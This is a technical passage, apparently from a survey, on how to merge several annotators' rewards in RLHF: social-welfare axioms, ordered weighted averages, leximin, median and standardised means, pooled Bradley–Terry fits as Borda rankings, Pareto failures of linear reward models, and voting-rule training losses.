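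The Nash product requires positive rewards because the product of two negative numbers is positive. The rewards (−2, −2, 1) have a product of 4 and would rank above (1, 1, 1), even though two annotators prefer (1, 1, 1) and the third is indifferent. Even allowing zeros breaks strict monotonicity, since (0, 1, 1) and (0, 5, 5) both have a product of 0.

An example from Zhong and colleagues illustrates the Pigou–Dalton column. Half of a population gives responses A, B and C rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the other half gives them 0, 0.5 and 1. Transferring half a unit from the better-off half to the worse-off half turns either A or C into B, so any rule that meets the strict form of the axiom must choose B. The plain mean gives all three responses 0.5, which leaves the choice to chance, and the maximum ranks A and C above B.

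### The separate-zeros column

The earlier proof used strict monotonicity to show that only the plain mean ignores separate shifts in the annotators' zeros. d'Aspremont and Gevers show in their survey that the weak form is enough. As before, symmetry and separate-zeros independence imply that any two reward vectors with the same total tie. If one vector has a higher total, subtracting the same amount from each of its entries until the totals match gives a lowered vector that ties with the other one. Weak monotonicity ranks the original above the lowered vector, and therefore above the other one too.

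This determines the column's entries for maximin, leximin, the maximum, the median and ordered weighted averages, because they are all symmetric and at least weakly monotonic. The Nash product and the other power means fail even when every annotator's zero point shifts by the same amount.

### Ordered weighted averages

An ordered weighted average weights each reward by its rank, from lowest to highest, like the Gini rule discussed earlier. The weights are nonnegative and sum to 1. With three annotators, weights of (1, 0, 0) give maximin, (0, 1, 0) the median, (0, 0, 1) the maximum and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) the plain mean. When the weights never increase from the lowest reward to the highest, economists call the rule a generalised Gini function.

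Most of the entries follow directly from the definition:

- Sorting discards the annotators' names, which gives symmetry.
- A small change in the rewards moves every sorted entry only slightly, which gives continuity.
- Adding a constant to everyone's reward, or multiplying by a positive number, preserves the order. The score rises by the same constant or grows by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same.
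- If every reward goes up, every sorted entry goes up, which gives weak monotonicity. The strict form also needs every weight to be positive.

For Pigou–Dalton it helps to rewrite the score. With weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, it equals

0.2 × (lowest) + 0.1 × (sum of the two lowest) + 0.2 × (sum of all three)

The first two coefficients are the differences between neighbouring weights. A transfer does not change the total, but it raises at least one of the other two sums and lowers neither, so the score rises if the weights are strictly decreasing.

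Like the earlier Gini rule, this one fails independence of unconcerned annotators. Suppose annotators 1 and 2 have rewards (0, 5.2) for one response and (2, 2) for another, and annotator 3 is indifferent between the two:

| Annotator 3's reward | Score of (0, 5.2, ·) | Score of (2, 2, ·) | Higher-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 5.2 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.56 | 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.60 | (2, 2, 10) |
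| −10 | 0.5 × (−10) + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 5.2 = −3.96 | 0.5 × (−10) + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 2 = −4.00 | (0, 5.2, −10) |

Choosing (0, 5.2) over (2, 2) lowers annotator 1's reward by 2 and raises annotator 2's by 3.2, which is 1.6 times as much. When annotator 3 has the highest reward, annotators 1 and 2 have weights of 0.5 and 0.3, so the gain would have to be at least 1.67 times the loss. When annotator 3 has the lowest, their weights are 0.3 and 0.2, and 1.5 times is enough. The ranking switches when annotator 3's reward passes 0.2, but we can't tell from annotator 3's comparisons which side of 0.2 that reward is on.

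Every other choice of unequal positive weights has the same problem. Let w_1, w_2 and w_3 be the weights on the lowest, middle and highest rewards, and suppose annotator 1's reward is below annotator 2's. The rate of exchange between these two annotators is w_1/w_2 if annotator 3 is above both, w_2/w_3 if below both, and w_1/w_3 if in between. Independence requires all three ratios to be equal. The first and third are equal only if w_2 = w_3, which makes the second ratio 1. The other two must then also be 1, so all the weights are equal.

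A restricted version of independence does hold, which applies only when everyone keeps the same place in the order from worst-off to best-off. d'Aspremont and Gevers report Ebert's result that the ordered weighted averages with positive weights are exactly the rules that satisfy this version along with strict monotonicity, symmetry, continuity, and both translation and scale independence. If the developer drops scale independence and adds Pigou–Dalton, an exponential mean with a negative α and rank-dependent weights on its terms also qualifies.

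In the running example, X = (3, 3, −1), Y = (2, 2, 0) and Z = (1, 1, 1) all score exactly 1 with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the weight on the lowest reward is below 0.5, X wins, and if it is above 0.5, Z wins. No ordered weighted average can put Y alone in first place. Annotator 3 has the lowest reward in all three (tied at Z), so the rule trades annotator 3's reward against the others' at the same rate from Z to Y as from Y to X. A developer who thinks the move from Z to Y is fair but the move from Y to X goes too far needs a curved g, such as the exponential mean's.

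Choosing the weights is also harder than choosing one α. Chen and Hooker complain that a longer list of decreasing weights only complicates the choice. They also discuss a simpler mix of total utility and the lowest utility. If a developer gives the mean a weight of 1 − λ and the lowest reward a weight of λ, the choice between X and Z switches at λ = 0.25. This mix meets only the weak form of Pigou–Dalton, because transfers between people above the bottom don't change its value.

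Reinforcement learning researchers have recently used the generalised Gini rule widely. *LEMUR* (2026) uses it to measure how well a single policy serves several teachers who give preference feedback, but does not train on it. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adopts it because a plain sum is efficient and impartial but generally not equitable. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) justifies it by the same three properties of efficiency, impartiality and equity, which correspond to monotonicity, symmetry and Pigou–Dalton. The rule has all three, but the argument leaves out independence of unconcerned annotators. This omission matters more when the entries are annotators' rewards, whose zero points nobody can observe, than when they are objectives that a designer has defined on known scales.

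### Leximin and the limits of compromise

To compare two reward vectors under leximin, we can cancel the entries they share and rank lower the vector with the lowest remaining entry. Leximin satisfies independence because an unconcerned annotator's reward is the same in both vectors, so it cancels whatever its size. Leximin also satisfies the strict form of Pigou–Dalton. A transfer replaces rewards a and b, where a < b, with two rewards that both exceed a. After cancelling, the lowest entry left is a, which is in the old vector, so the old vector ranks lower.

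As noted earlier, leximin fails continuity, and maximin fails strict monotonicity and independence. Maximin satisfies the weak form of Pigou–Dalton because a transfer can't lower the minimum, but it fails the strict form because changing (5, 3, −1) to (4, 4, −1) leaves the minimum unchanged.

The table contains no continuous rule that is strictly averse to inequality, ignores unconcerned annotators and depends on neither the common zero nor the common unit. A theorem that Deschamps and Gevers proved in the 1970s explains why. With three or more annotators, any rule that satisfies strict monotonicity, symmetry, independence, translation independence and scale independence is leximin, the mirror image of leximin that starts from the highest reward, or a rule that agrees with the plain mean whenever two totals differ. A developer who wants to trade some total reward for equality must therefore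 accept leximin and its discontinuity or give up one of the five axioms. The exponential mean violates scale independence, the Nash product violates translation independence, and the ordered weighted average violates independence.

### Maximum and median

The maximum ranks (3, 1, 1) equal to (3, 2, 1), so it is only weakly monotonic. It also fails independence. When annotator 3's reward is 0, it ranks rewards of (1, 3) for annotators 1 and 2 above (1, 2), but when annotator 3's reward is 5, it ranks them equally. A transfer can lower the maximum, as when (3, 2, 0) becomes (2.5, 2, 0.5).

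The median, which is the middle reward when the number of annotators is odd, ranks (0, 1, 2) and (0, 1, 3) equally. It also fails independence. Suppose the rewards for annotators 1 and 2 are (0, 5) in one option and (2, 3) in the other. If annotator 3's reward is 0 in both, the medians are 0 and 2, but if it is 10 in both, they are 5 and 3, so the ranking reverses. The median fails Pigou–Dalton too, because rewording X to transfer reward from annotator 2 to annotator 3, changing (3, 3, −1) to (3, 2, 0), lowers the median from 3 to 2.

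The median picks X in the running example, and would still pick it if annotator 3's reward for X were −1,000. This is a serious fault if annotator 3 is sincere, but it is useful if annotators exaggerate to get their way, because someone whose reward is already below the median can't lower the median by reporting an even lower reward. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses a median for this reason, but warns that high-dimensional rewards, uncertainty and policy optimisation can make median rules open to manipulation again.

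That paper takes the median of the labelers' reward parameters, one coordinate at a time, which differs from taking the median of their rewards for each response. Suppose rewards are weighted sums of three features, and three labelers have weights (3, 0, 0), (0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 3). A response with features (1, 1, 1) gives each labeler a reward of 3. The median weight on every feature is 0, so this response ties with one with features (0, 0, 0), which gives each labeler a reward of 0. The median of parameters can therefore violate even weak monotonicity.

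### Standardising each annotator's rewards

Within one list of responses, averaging the standardised rewards amounts to taking a weighted sum of the rewards, where each annotator's weight is 1 divided by their standard deviation. Every weight is positive, so a response ranks above another if it is better for at least one annotator and worse for none. An annotator who gives two responses equal rewards contributes nothing to the difference between their averages.

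Standardising removes separate zeros and units, but only by making the ranking of two responses depend on the others in the list. Adding a third response can therefore reverse the first two:

| List | X = (3, 3, −1) | Z = (1, 1, 1) | W = (−5, −5, −2) | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X and Z | 0.33 | −0.33 | | X |
| X, Z and W | 0.56 | 0.71 | −1.27 | Z |

All three annotators like W least, yet adding it reverses the order of X and Z. W increases the standard deviation from 1 to 3.4 for annotators 1 and 2, but only from 1 to 1.25 for annotator 3, so annotator 3's preferences gain influence. d'Aspremont and Gevers attribute the same objection to Kenneth Arrow, who raised it against adding up utilities scaled from 0 to 1. They suggest that the objection is weaker if the list always contains the worst outcome each person can imagine. A developer who standardises on a fixed sample could approximate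 this by including some very bad responses.

Raising an annotator's reward for a response can also make that response lose. Suppose annotator 1 gives three responses rewards of 10, 0 and 5, while annotator 2 gives them 0, 5 and 1. The first response wins. If annotator 1 raises the first response's reward from 10 to 100, the second response wins, because dividing by the higher standard deviation shrinks annotator 1's preference for the first response over the second. The rule is monotonic within any fixed list of rewards, but not when the list changes in this way.

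Symmetry fails because the weights differ. If annotators 1 and 2 have standard deviations of 1 and 4, a response with rewards (1, 0) beats one with rewards (0, 1). Pigou–Dalton fails for the same reason. Taking one unit of reward from annotator 1 lowers the total four times as much as giving it to annotator 2 raises it, however badly off annotator 2 is. Swapping two annotators' complete reward functions still changes nothing, so the result doesn't depend on which annotator is which. The rule is continuous as long as nobody is indifferent among all the responses. It is dangerous close to that point, because an annotator's rewards of (0.001, 0, 0) for three responses become identical to (1, 0, 0) after standardising.

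This method is already used to merge several kinds of reward. The training algorithm GRPO samples a group of responses to a prompt and standardises their rewards within the group. If a developer adds up the rewards first, standardising the totals can't change the ranking. *GDPO* (2026) standardises each reward separately before adding them, so that different combinations of rewards remain distinguishable. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on training models to caption images, proves that responses with equal weighted sums can then receive different scores. Both papers present this as an advantage. But if the rewards came from different annotators, each person's influence would depend on which responses the model happened to sample.

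### The Inada-inspired transformation

Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, propose another choice of g. They start from the Inada conditions in economics, which describe a utility function that is extremely steep near zero and flattens as consumption grows. With the parameters that worked best in their tests, the transformation is

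g(r) = log(1 + r) if r > 0, and g(r) = 2r if r ≤ 0

The general version has a threshold τ in place of 0, a penalty factor β in place of 2, and a parameter γ that controls how quickly the upper part flattens.

They designed this method to combine rewards for different qualities of a response, not rewards from different people. They trained Gemma 2B, a small language model, with one reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, and transformed only the harmlessness reward. Another language model compared its responses with those of a baseline trained on the plain sum of the two rewards. Excluding ties, the new model won 75% of comparisons on harmlessness and 52% on helpfulness. When they reduced β to 1, helpfulness fell sharply because the model often dodged questions. The experiment shows that a curved reward can work in training, but a judge's preference for safer answers isn't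 evidence about how to treat annotators fairly.

Still, one can apply g to every annotator's reward and add up the results. This rule satisfies strict monotonicity, symmetry, continuity and independence. It meets Pigou–Dalton only in the weak form, because g is linear below the threshold. If β were below 1, g would become steeper at the threshold and even the weak form would fail. In the running example, the sums are 0.77 for X, 2.20 for Y and 2.08 for Z, so Y wins. Adding 5 to all the rewards makes X win, and doubling them makes Z win, so the rule is neither translation nor scale independent.

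The straight section also undermines part of the original motivation. Maura-Rivero and colleagues object that plain averaging doesn't adequately separate one extremely low reward from several mildly low ones. But applying the same g to every entry gives both (−3, 0, 0) and (−1, −1, −1) a score of −6. Once two annotators are below the threshold, the rule gives no priority to the worse-off one. A threshold makes sense for harmlessness, where a developer can decide what is safe enough, but a threshold for an annotator's reward requires a zero point that comparisons don't provide.

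### Choosing what to give up

The best choice depends mostly on what the developer knows about the annotators' zeros and units:

- The plain mean gives up strict Pigou–Dalton. It is the sensible default when comparisons are the only evidence, because every alternative that is averse to inequality needs more information or depends on the list of responses.
- The exponential mean with a negative α gives up scale and separate-zeros independence. It suits a developer who has measured everyone against the same reference sample and can explain α as a limit on how much one person may lose.
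- An ordered weighted average gives up independence of unconcerned annotators and separate-zeros independence. It is reasonable for a fixed panel with a credible common zero but an uncertain common unit, especially if relative position matters in itself. It is a poor choice if annotators join and leave.
- Maximin gives up strict monotonicity and independence, and leximin gives up continuity. Both need comparable levels but no common unit, since they only use which rewards are higher. They suit a handful of groups with plenty of data each. Leximin is better for choosing among a few finished candidates than for training.
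- The Nash product and other power means give up translation independence. They make sense when zero has a definite meaning, such as a fallback reply that everyone would accept, and every response under consideration is better than that for everybody. Nash also allows each annotator to have a different unit.
- The median gives up strict monotonicity, independence and Pigou–Dalton. A developer might accept this if exaggerated or corrupted labels are a bigger threat than neglecting a sincere minority.
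- The maximum and the exponential mean with a positive α give up Pigou–Dalton in order to favour enthusiasm. That could suit a tool that suggests slogans, where one person's favourite is worth more than something everyone finds acceptable, but not a general assistant.
- The mean of standardised rewards gives up symmetry between rewards, Pigou–Dalton and the independence of two responses from a third. It is defensible when some annotators choose much more consistently than others for reasons unrelated to how much they care, provided the developer standardises on a fixed sample.

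## Reward models trained on pooled comparisons

The rules compared so far all take reward vectors as input. To train a pooled reward model, a developer instead fits it to all the annotators' comparisons without using their identities. This also merges the annotators' preferences, but by a rule the developer did not choose.

### An unrestricted fit ranks by Borda score

Suppose the developer draws pairs at random from a list of candidate responses to one prompt. Let P(y, z) be the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers y to z. The Borda score of y is the average of P(y, z) over all responses z in the list, with P(y, y) set to one half.

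Suppose also that the data are unlimited and that the fit can give each response any reward, independently of the others. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof that the Bradley–Terry fit then ranks responses by their Borda scores. Here σ denotes the logistic function.

1. The fit minimises the average of −P(y, z) log σ(r(y) − r(z)) over randomly drawn y and z.
2. A small increase in r(y) changes this loss in proportion to the average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y, z) over z. Each term is the predicted chance that y beats z minus the actual chance. At the minimum the average is zero, so the predicted average chance of winning equals the Borda score for every response.
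3. Hold the fitted rewards fixed and let f(t) be the average of σ(t − r(z)) over z. Every term increases with t, so f does too. Step 2 says that the Borda score of y is f(r(y)).
4. The function f is the same for all responses, so one response has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

The proof works only if the minimum exists. It doesn't exist if, for example, one response wins every comparison, because that response's reward then grows without limit. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation in step 2 to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on ranking tournament players.

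In the running example, a random annotator prefers X to Y in 58% of comparisons, Y to Z in 58%, and X to Z in 63%. On average, X therefore wins 60% of the time against the other two responses, Y wins 50% and Z wins 40%. The fitted rewards are 0.28 for X, 0 for Y and −0.28 for Z, which rank the responses in the same order as the plain mean.

### Strong preferences

The pooled model can rank responses differently from the plain mean when an annotator feels strongly. For example, if X's rewards were (3, 3, −10) instead of (3, 3, −1) and Z's were (1, 1, 1), annotators 1 and 2 would each pick X over Z 88% of the time and annotator 3 would almost never pick it. A random annotator would then pick X 58.7% of the time. With only these two responses, the pooled model matches that rate by giving X a reward log(0.587/0.413), or 0.35, higher than Z's, even though X's mean reward is −1.33 and Z's is 1.

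Lowering annotator 3's reward for X from −1 to −10 reduces X's lead in the pooled model only from 0.52 to 0.35. Lowering it to −1,000 has no further visible effect, because an annotator can't do more than reject a response every time. The pooled fit therefore limits the influence of both exaggerated and sincere objections, as the median does.

More data would not help, because pooled comparisons of these two responses would look the same if three annotators each preferred X by 0.35. Those annotators would also pick X 58.7% of the time, but for them X would have the higher mean reward.

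Halpern and colleagues report bounds on how much mean reward pooling can lose. They scale each annotator's rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and assume that annotators choose by the Bradley–Terry formula with reward differences multiplied by β, so a larger β means more consistent choices. They measure the loss as the ratio of the highest achievable mean reward to the mean reward of the response with the best Borda score. For large β, the worst-case ratio is at least about β and at most of order β². The loss can grow with β because very consistent annotators choose almost the same way whether their preference is slight or strong. No method that gets a single anonymous comparison from each annotator can guarantee a ratio lower than about β/2. Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a policy directly on the pairwise preferences without computing a reward, reaches β/2.

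### Dependence on the other responses

As the earlier Borda example showed, a third response can decide which of two others ranks higher. The pooled fit therefore depends on which responses the developer happened to sample. Take the original X = (3, 3, −1) and Z, and add a cold, clinical reply V with rewards (−3, −3, 0):

| Sampled responses | X's average chance of winning | Z's average chance of winning | Higher-ranked |
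|---|---|---|---|
| X, Z, V | 0.691 | 0.636 | X |
| X, Z, V and a paraphrase of V | 0.712 | 0.723 | Z |

The paraphrase has the same rewards as V and adds no information about X or Z. But Z beats V 90% of the time, while X beats V only 75% of the time because annotator 3 prefers V to X. Each extra copy of V therefore raises Z relative to X. The plain mean ranks X above Z in both rows because it scores each response using only that response's reward vector.

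Fitting a separate reward function to each annotator avoids the problem if each annotator's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. The annotator's true reward differences then fit every pair exactly, whichever pairs the developer samples. A mixture of different annotators generally doesn't follow the model, so no single reward function fits every pair exactly, and the pooled fit depends on how often each pair appears.

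Near-duplicates are common because a language model tends to give the same few answers in many wordings. Ariel Procaccia and colleagues, whose work Halpern and colleagues survey, therefore require a reward model to be robust to approximate clones, meaning that adding a response very similar to an existing one should give the two nearly the same reward and leave all other rewards nearly unchanged. The standard fit fails this condition, so Procaccia and colleagues modify it by weighting each response by the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other candidate, and by adding a penalty on large rewards. V and its paraphrase would then split V's former weight between them, so X would stay ahead.

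The developer still has to decide how to measure similarity. If a polite refusal and a rude one score as very similar, they will count as one answer, even if annotators care about the difference.

### Conditions on rankings

Researchers usually judge pooled models by conditions on rankings, some of which share a name with an axiom for reward vectors.

Ordinal monotonicity requires that a response never fall in the merged ranking because an annotator moved it up in their own. The monotonicity axiom for reward vectors instead compares two responses while every annotator's rewards stay fixed.

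Pareto optimality requires the merged ranking to put one response above another whenever every annotator does. This is weak monotonicity stated in terms of rankings. It is a property of a rule, whereas a response is Pareto optimal if no alternative is better for someone and worse for nobody.

An unrestricted pooled fit satisfies both conditions. For Pareto optimality, suppose everyone prefers y to y′. Then each annotator is at least as likely to pick y over any third response as to pick y′ over it, and y also wins the direct comparison with y′, so y has the higher Borda score.

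Pairwise majority consistency requires that if a ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the merged ranking must be that ranking. It has no counterpart among the axioms for reward vectors, and the pooled model violates it. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40 rank them B, C, A. Majorities prefer A to B, A to C and B to C, so the merged ranking should be A, B, C. But A wins 60% of its comparisons, while B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, an average of 70%, so the pooled model ranks B first.

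This failure is much easier to defend than a failure of Pareto optimality would be, because A is the last choice of 40 people and B is nobody's last choice. Any rule that gives weight to strong preferences must sometimes overrule a majority, whereas pairwise majority consistency requires, for instance, choosing (3, 3, −10) over (1, 1, 1). Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, also note that if a share p of annotators want one thing and the rest want another, pairwise majority consistency makes the result jump from one side's wishes to the other's as p passes one half. They suggest that a gradual compromise might be better in many applications.

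### When responses share weights

A real reward model computes all its rewards from one set of weights. This lets it score new responses, but can also make it violate Pareto optimality.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study the simplest case, which they call linear social choice. Each response has a list of numerical features, and its reward is a weighted sum of them, as when training only the last layer of a reward model. Each annotator also ranks responses by a weighted sum, with their own weights, and the developer sees everyone's complete ranking. Even under these generous assumptions, fitting the shared weights with the Bradley–Terry loss or other common convex losses can reverse a unanimous preference.

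A smaller version of their example has three annotators, four responses and two features. Each annotator always picks the response they rank higher.

| Response | Features | Annotators 1 and 2, weights (1, 2) | Annotator 3, weights (−1, 0) | Pooled fit, weights (0.33, 0.21) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 4 | −2 | 0.87 |
| B | (1, 1) | 3 | −1 | 0.54 |
| C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C′ | (−0.01, 0.01) | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.001 |

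All three annotators prefer C′ to C and disagree about every other pair, but the fitted model prefers C. Whichever way the model ranks a disputed pair, a large difference in reward makes some annotator's choice very unlikely under the model, so the disputed pairs keep the weights small and largely determine their direction. Hollender and Kraiczy compare this to a limited budget that goes mostly to comparisons that are frequent or involve large differences in features. C and C′ are so similar that changing the weights hardly improves the fit for that pair.

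The mistake in this example is tiny, and moving C′ to (−0.1, 0.1) corrects it. But if the dataset contained many copies of A, B and C, the disputed pairs would outweigh the unanimous pair at that distance too.

Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, point out an incorrect weight vector in the original proof. Ge and colleagues give the majority the weights (1, 1), but with their features these weights rank C above C′. A larger second weight, as in the table, corrects the error.

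### Repairing the ranking

One possible fix is to train only on the majority's choice for each pair. Ge and colleagues show that this restores pairwise majority consistency for linear rewards, but they also prove that every linear rule using only the majority's choices fails Pareto optimality.

They therefore build the ranking one position at a time, using Copeland scores. A response's Copeland score is the number of other responses it beats by majority. The rule considers only weights that respect every unanimous preference. Among the responses that such weights can put first, it picks the one with the highest Copeland score. Keeping that response first, it fills second place in the same way, and so on. Checking whether a response can take a given place means solving a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly.

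Ge and colleagues call the rule leximax Copeland subject to PO and prove that it satisfies Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency. It also puts a response first if more than half of the annotators do, and a response in first place stays there if an annotator moves it up. The developer needs only the unanimous and majority preferences, which sampling can estimate, not complete rankings. But the rule returns nothing if no set of weights fits all the unanimous preferences. Ge and colleagues rule this out by assuming that annotators rank by weighted sums of the model's features, which may not be true of real annotators.

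Nasipuri and colleagues drop that assumption by giving each response its own correction, or slack, on top of the weighted sum. Their linear program finds the smallest total slack for which every unanimous and majority preference holds by a fixed margin. Majorities can form a cycle, as when most people prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A. The method then discards enough majority preferences to break the cycle but keeps every unanimous one. Slack can produce any ranking, so a solution always exists, and the rewards with slack satisfy both conditions on any dataset.

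The guarantee covers only the responses in the dataset. A new response has no slack, so the developer has to score it by the weights alone, and these may violate both conditions. A second program therefore also penalises the weights for each preference they fail to satisfy by themselves. Nasipuri and colleagues tested both on 500 questions from the deliberation data of the Habermas Machine, in which five people ranked four AI-written statements on each topic. They counted the preferences that the weights reversed without the slack:

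| Method | Unanimous preferences | Other majority preferences | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Bradley–Terry fit | 2.24% | 22.71% | 17.51% |
| First program | 0.65% | 1.91% | 1.59% |
| Second program | 0.44% | 1.72% | 1.39% |

They report a 16.12% reduction in violations, which is in percentage points (from 17.51% to 1.39%); the relative fall is 92%. However, they counted violations on the same preferences they used to fit the weights. With 768 weights and 2,000 statements, much of the improvement may not carry over to new questions. The first row is still informative because a linear Bradley–Terry fit reversed about one unanimous preference in 45 on real data.

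### More flexible models and better-balanced data

A more flexible reward function doesn't remove the problem completely. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that polynomials of any fixed degree can fail both Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency, even with two features and three annotators.

They start with two responses that have identical features. They place the others so that the best possible rewards lie on a linear function and on no other polynomial of the allowed degree. Then they move the two identical responses slightly apart, in a direction that every annotator likes but along which the linear function falls. The fitted function barely changes, so it ranks that pair in the opposite order to every annotator. They also prove the Pareto failure for small neural networks with one hidden layer, and conjecture that it extends to transformers.

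These proofs fix the model first and then choose the data, and the example for degree d needs d(d + 1) + 2 responses. For any given set of responses, a polynomial of high enough degree can assign any rewards, so the Borda result again guarantees Pareto optimality. The theorems therefore show that no fixed degree guarantees Pareto optimality on every dataset, but not that a large reward model, trained in full, will reverse unanimous preferences in its own training data.

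Large groups of people are rarely unanimous, so Hollender and Kraiczy mainly have in mind cases where the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. A Pareto failure in these cases means that the model gives a higher reward to an answer that is both less helpful and more toxic.

For linear rewards, they also show that suitable data can prevent the failure. Each comparison defines an arrow from one response's features to the other's. If the arrows have the same length and point in all directions equally often, and at least two voters differ, the fitted weights agree with every unanimous preference, even on pairs missing from the data. Pairwise majority consistency can still fail. A developer can easily rescale the arrows to equal length without changing anyone's choices. Covering all directions evenly is harder and may require reweighting the comparisons or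 collecting new ones.

### One label per pair

*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) argues that RLHF works well in practice, even though pooled models fail such basic conditions, because of how developers collect labels. They usually pay for only one label per pair, since a second would double the cost. Suppose that exactly one annotator compares each pair of responses to a prompt, and that the fit is unrestricted. Ranking by Borda score then means ranking by number of wins. If the labels are consistent with some ranking, its first response wins every comparison, the second wins all but one, and so on, so the fit recovers that ranking and therefore satisfies pairwise majority consistency.

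But the "majority" on each pair is a single label. If a separately chosen random annotator labels each of the three pairs in the running example, the labels agree with the population's majority ranking, X, Y, Z, with probability 0.577 × 0.577 × 0.627, or about 21%. The theorem shows that the fit is faithful to the recorded labels, but it doesn't explain why RLHF would reflect what most people want.

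When several people label each pair, Xiao and colleagues recommend replacing their labels with the majority label before fitting the reward model. If everyone's complete rankings are available, an unrestricted reward model fitted this way ranks responses by Copeland score and satisfies both Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency. In the example with 100 annotators, it ranks A first. According to Halpern and colleagues, many deployed systems already take a majority vote. Majority voting loses even more information about strength of preference, since a 51–49 split counts the same as a 99–1 split.

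### Losses that imitate other voting rules

Developers can also change the voting rule by changing the training loss. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, propose two such losses. Let Δ be the reward of the response an annotator chose minus the reward of the one they rejected:

| Loss | Penalty for one comparison | Intended rule |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | log(1 + exp(−Δ)) | Borda |
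| Soft Kemeny | σ(−Δ/τ) | Kemeny |
| Soft Copeland | −tanh(k(σ(Δ/τ) − 1/2)) + (λ/2)Δ² | Copeland |

Kemeny's rule chooses the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual comparisons. When τ is small, the Soft Kemeny penalty is close to 1 for each comparison the ranking contradicts and close to 0 for any other, so the total is close to the number of contradictions. An and colleagues prove that, as τ approaches 0, the fitted ranking approaches the Kemeny ranking, or the best approximation of it that the reward model can represent.

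Their case for Soft Copeland is weaker. They prove that the loss gets the majority's direction right for one pair in isolation, which the Bradley–Terry loss also does. They also prove that a related score approaches a count of wins when the reward function stays fixed. Neither result establishes which ranking minimises the total loss over many pairs.

That ranking depends on the settings, and it differs from Copeland's in two extreme cases. When k is very large, even very small reward differences bring the first term close to −1 for a comparison the ranking agrees with and 1 for one it contradicts. The second term is then negligible, so the total essentially depends only on the number of contradicted comparisons, which is what Kemeny's rule minimizes. When λ is very large, all the reward differences are small, so the tanh is nearly linear and the fit ranks by Borda score.

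An and colleagues tested the losses on synthetic preferences over five to nine alternatives, with each alternative's reward free to take any value. When the preferences came from a mixture of hidden groups and one alternative beat every other by majority, the Soft Kemeny fit always chose it, but the Bradley–Terry fit often didn't. An and colleagues also list Pareto optimality as a property of the Bradley–Terry loss and of Kemeny's rule restricted to linear rewards. Both methods have this property when rewards are unrestricted, but Ge and colleagues give counterexamples to both when rewards are linear.

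*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* offers a compromise between representing groups in proportion to their size and choosing the response that a majority prefers to each alternative. But changing the voting rule can't recover how strongly annotators prefer one response to another. Borda, Copeland and Kemeny all rank a response with annotator rewards of (3, 3, −10) above one with rewards of (1, 1, 1).

### When to keep annotator identities

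Whether a developer needs identities depends first on the intended rule:

| Intended rule | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| Borda ranking of the sampled responses | Anonymous |
| Copeland, Kemeny or another rule based on votes for each pair | Anonymous, with several annotators per pair |
| Plain mean of the annotators' rewards | Several from each annotator, with identities |
| Exponential mean with negative α, or maximin | Several from each annotator, with identities, and a common zero |

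When all annotators have the same reward function, the pooled fit recovers it and every rule in the table produces the same ranking, so the choice of rule matters little.

The developer can check this with a small pilot study in which annotators compare the same pairs twice, far enough apart that they don't remember their first answers. For a given pair, let p_i be the probability that annotator i picks the first response, and let p be the average of these probabilities. Two answers from different, randomly chosen annotators agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². For two answers from the same annotator, the average probability of agreement is higher by twice the variance of the p_i. If the annotators differ only through noise, the variance is zero and the two rates are equal.

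In a large population where two thirds of people have annotator 1's rewards and one third have annotator 3's, two answers about X and Z would agree 79% of the time if they came from the same person and 53% of the time if they came from different people. If everyone picked X with probability 0.63, both rates would be 53%. The developer should look at the gap between the two rates separately for different kinds of prompts, because an average over thousands of uncontroversial questions can hide strong disagreement on a few others.

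If the pilot is inconclusive, it is safer to store a random code for each annotator with their labels. The code doesn't have to reveal who the annotator is, and the developer can delete it later.

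## Training a policy on the merged reward

A developer who has kept the annotators' identities can train a language model in four steps:

1. Fit all the individual reward functions together, using everyone's comparisons.
2. Give the rewards a common zero and unit, for example with a fixed reference sample.
3. Merge the rewards by the chosen rule.
4. Use reinforcement learning to raise the merged reward, with a KL penalty.

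The axioms that guide step 3 determine how the merged reward ranks responses, but not how far apart the merged rewards are, which also affects training. They also don't specify whether to merge the annotators' rewards for each response or each annotator's average reward under the whole policy.

### Fitting the individual reward functions

In both 2024 papers that merge learned rewards, a language model first turns each prompt and response into a long list of D numbers, called features. A shared function compresses the list to k numbers, and each annotator's reward is a weighted sum of those k numbers. Zhong and colleagues use a linear function, while Park and colleagues also allow more flexible ones, such as neural networks. Both groups jointly fit the shared function and each annotator's weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

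Sharing reduces the number of weights to learn. With 4,096 features and 1,000 annotators, separate linear reward functions have about 4.1 million weights. If k is 10, a linear shared function has 40,960 weights and each annotator has 10, for a total of about 51,000. An annotator who joins later needs only 10 new weights.

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, sort annotators into groups instead. They start with one reward model per group and assign each annotator to the model that makes the annotator's choices most probable. They then refit each model to its members' choices and repeat both steps until convergence. The developer needs to know which choices came from the same person, but doesn't need to know the groups beforehand.

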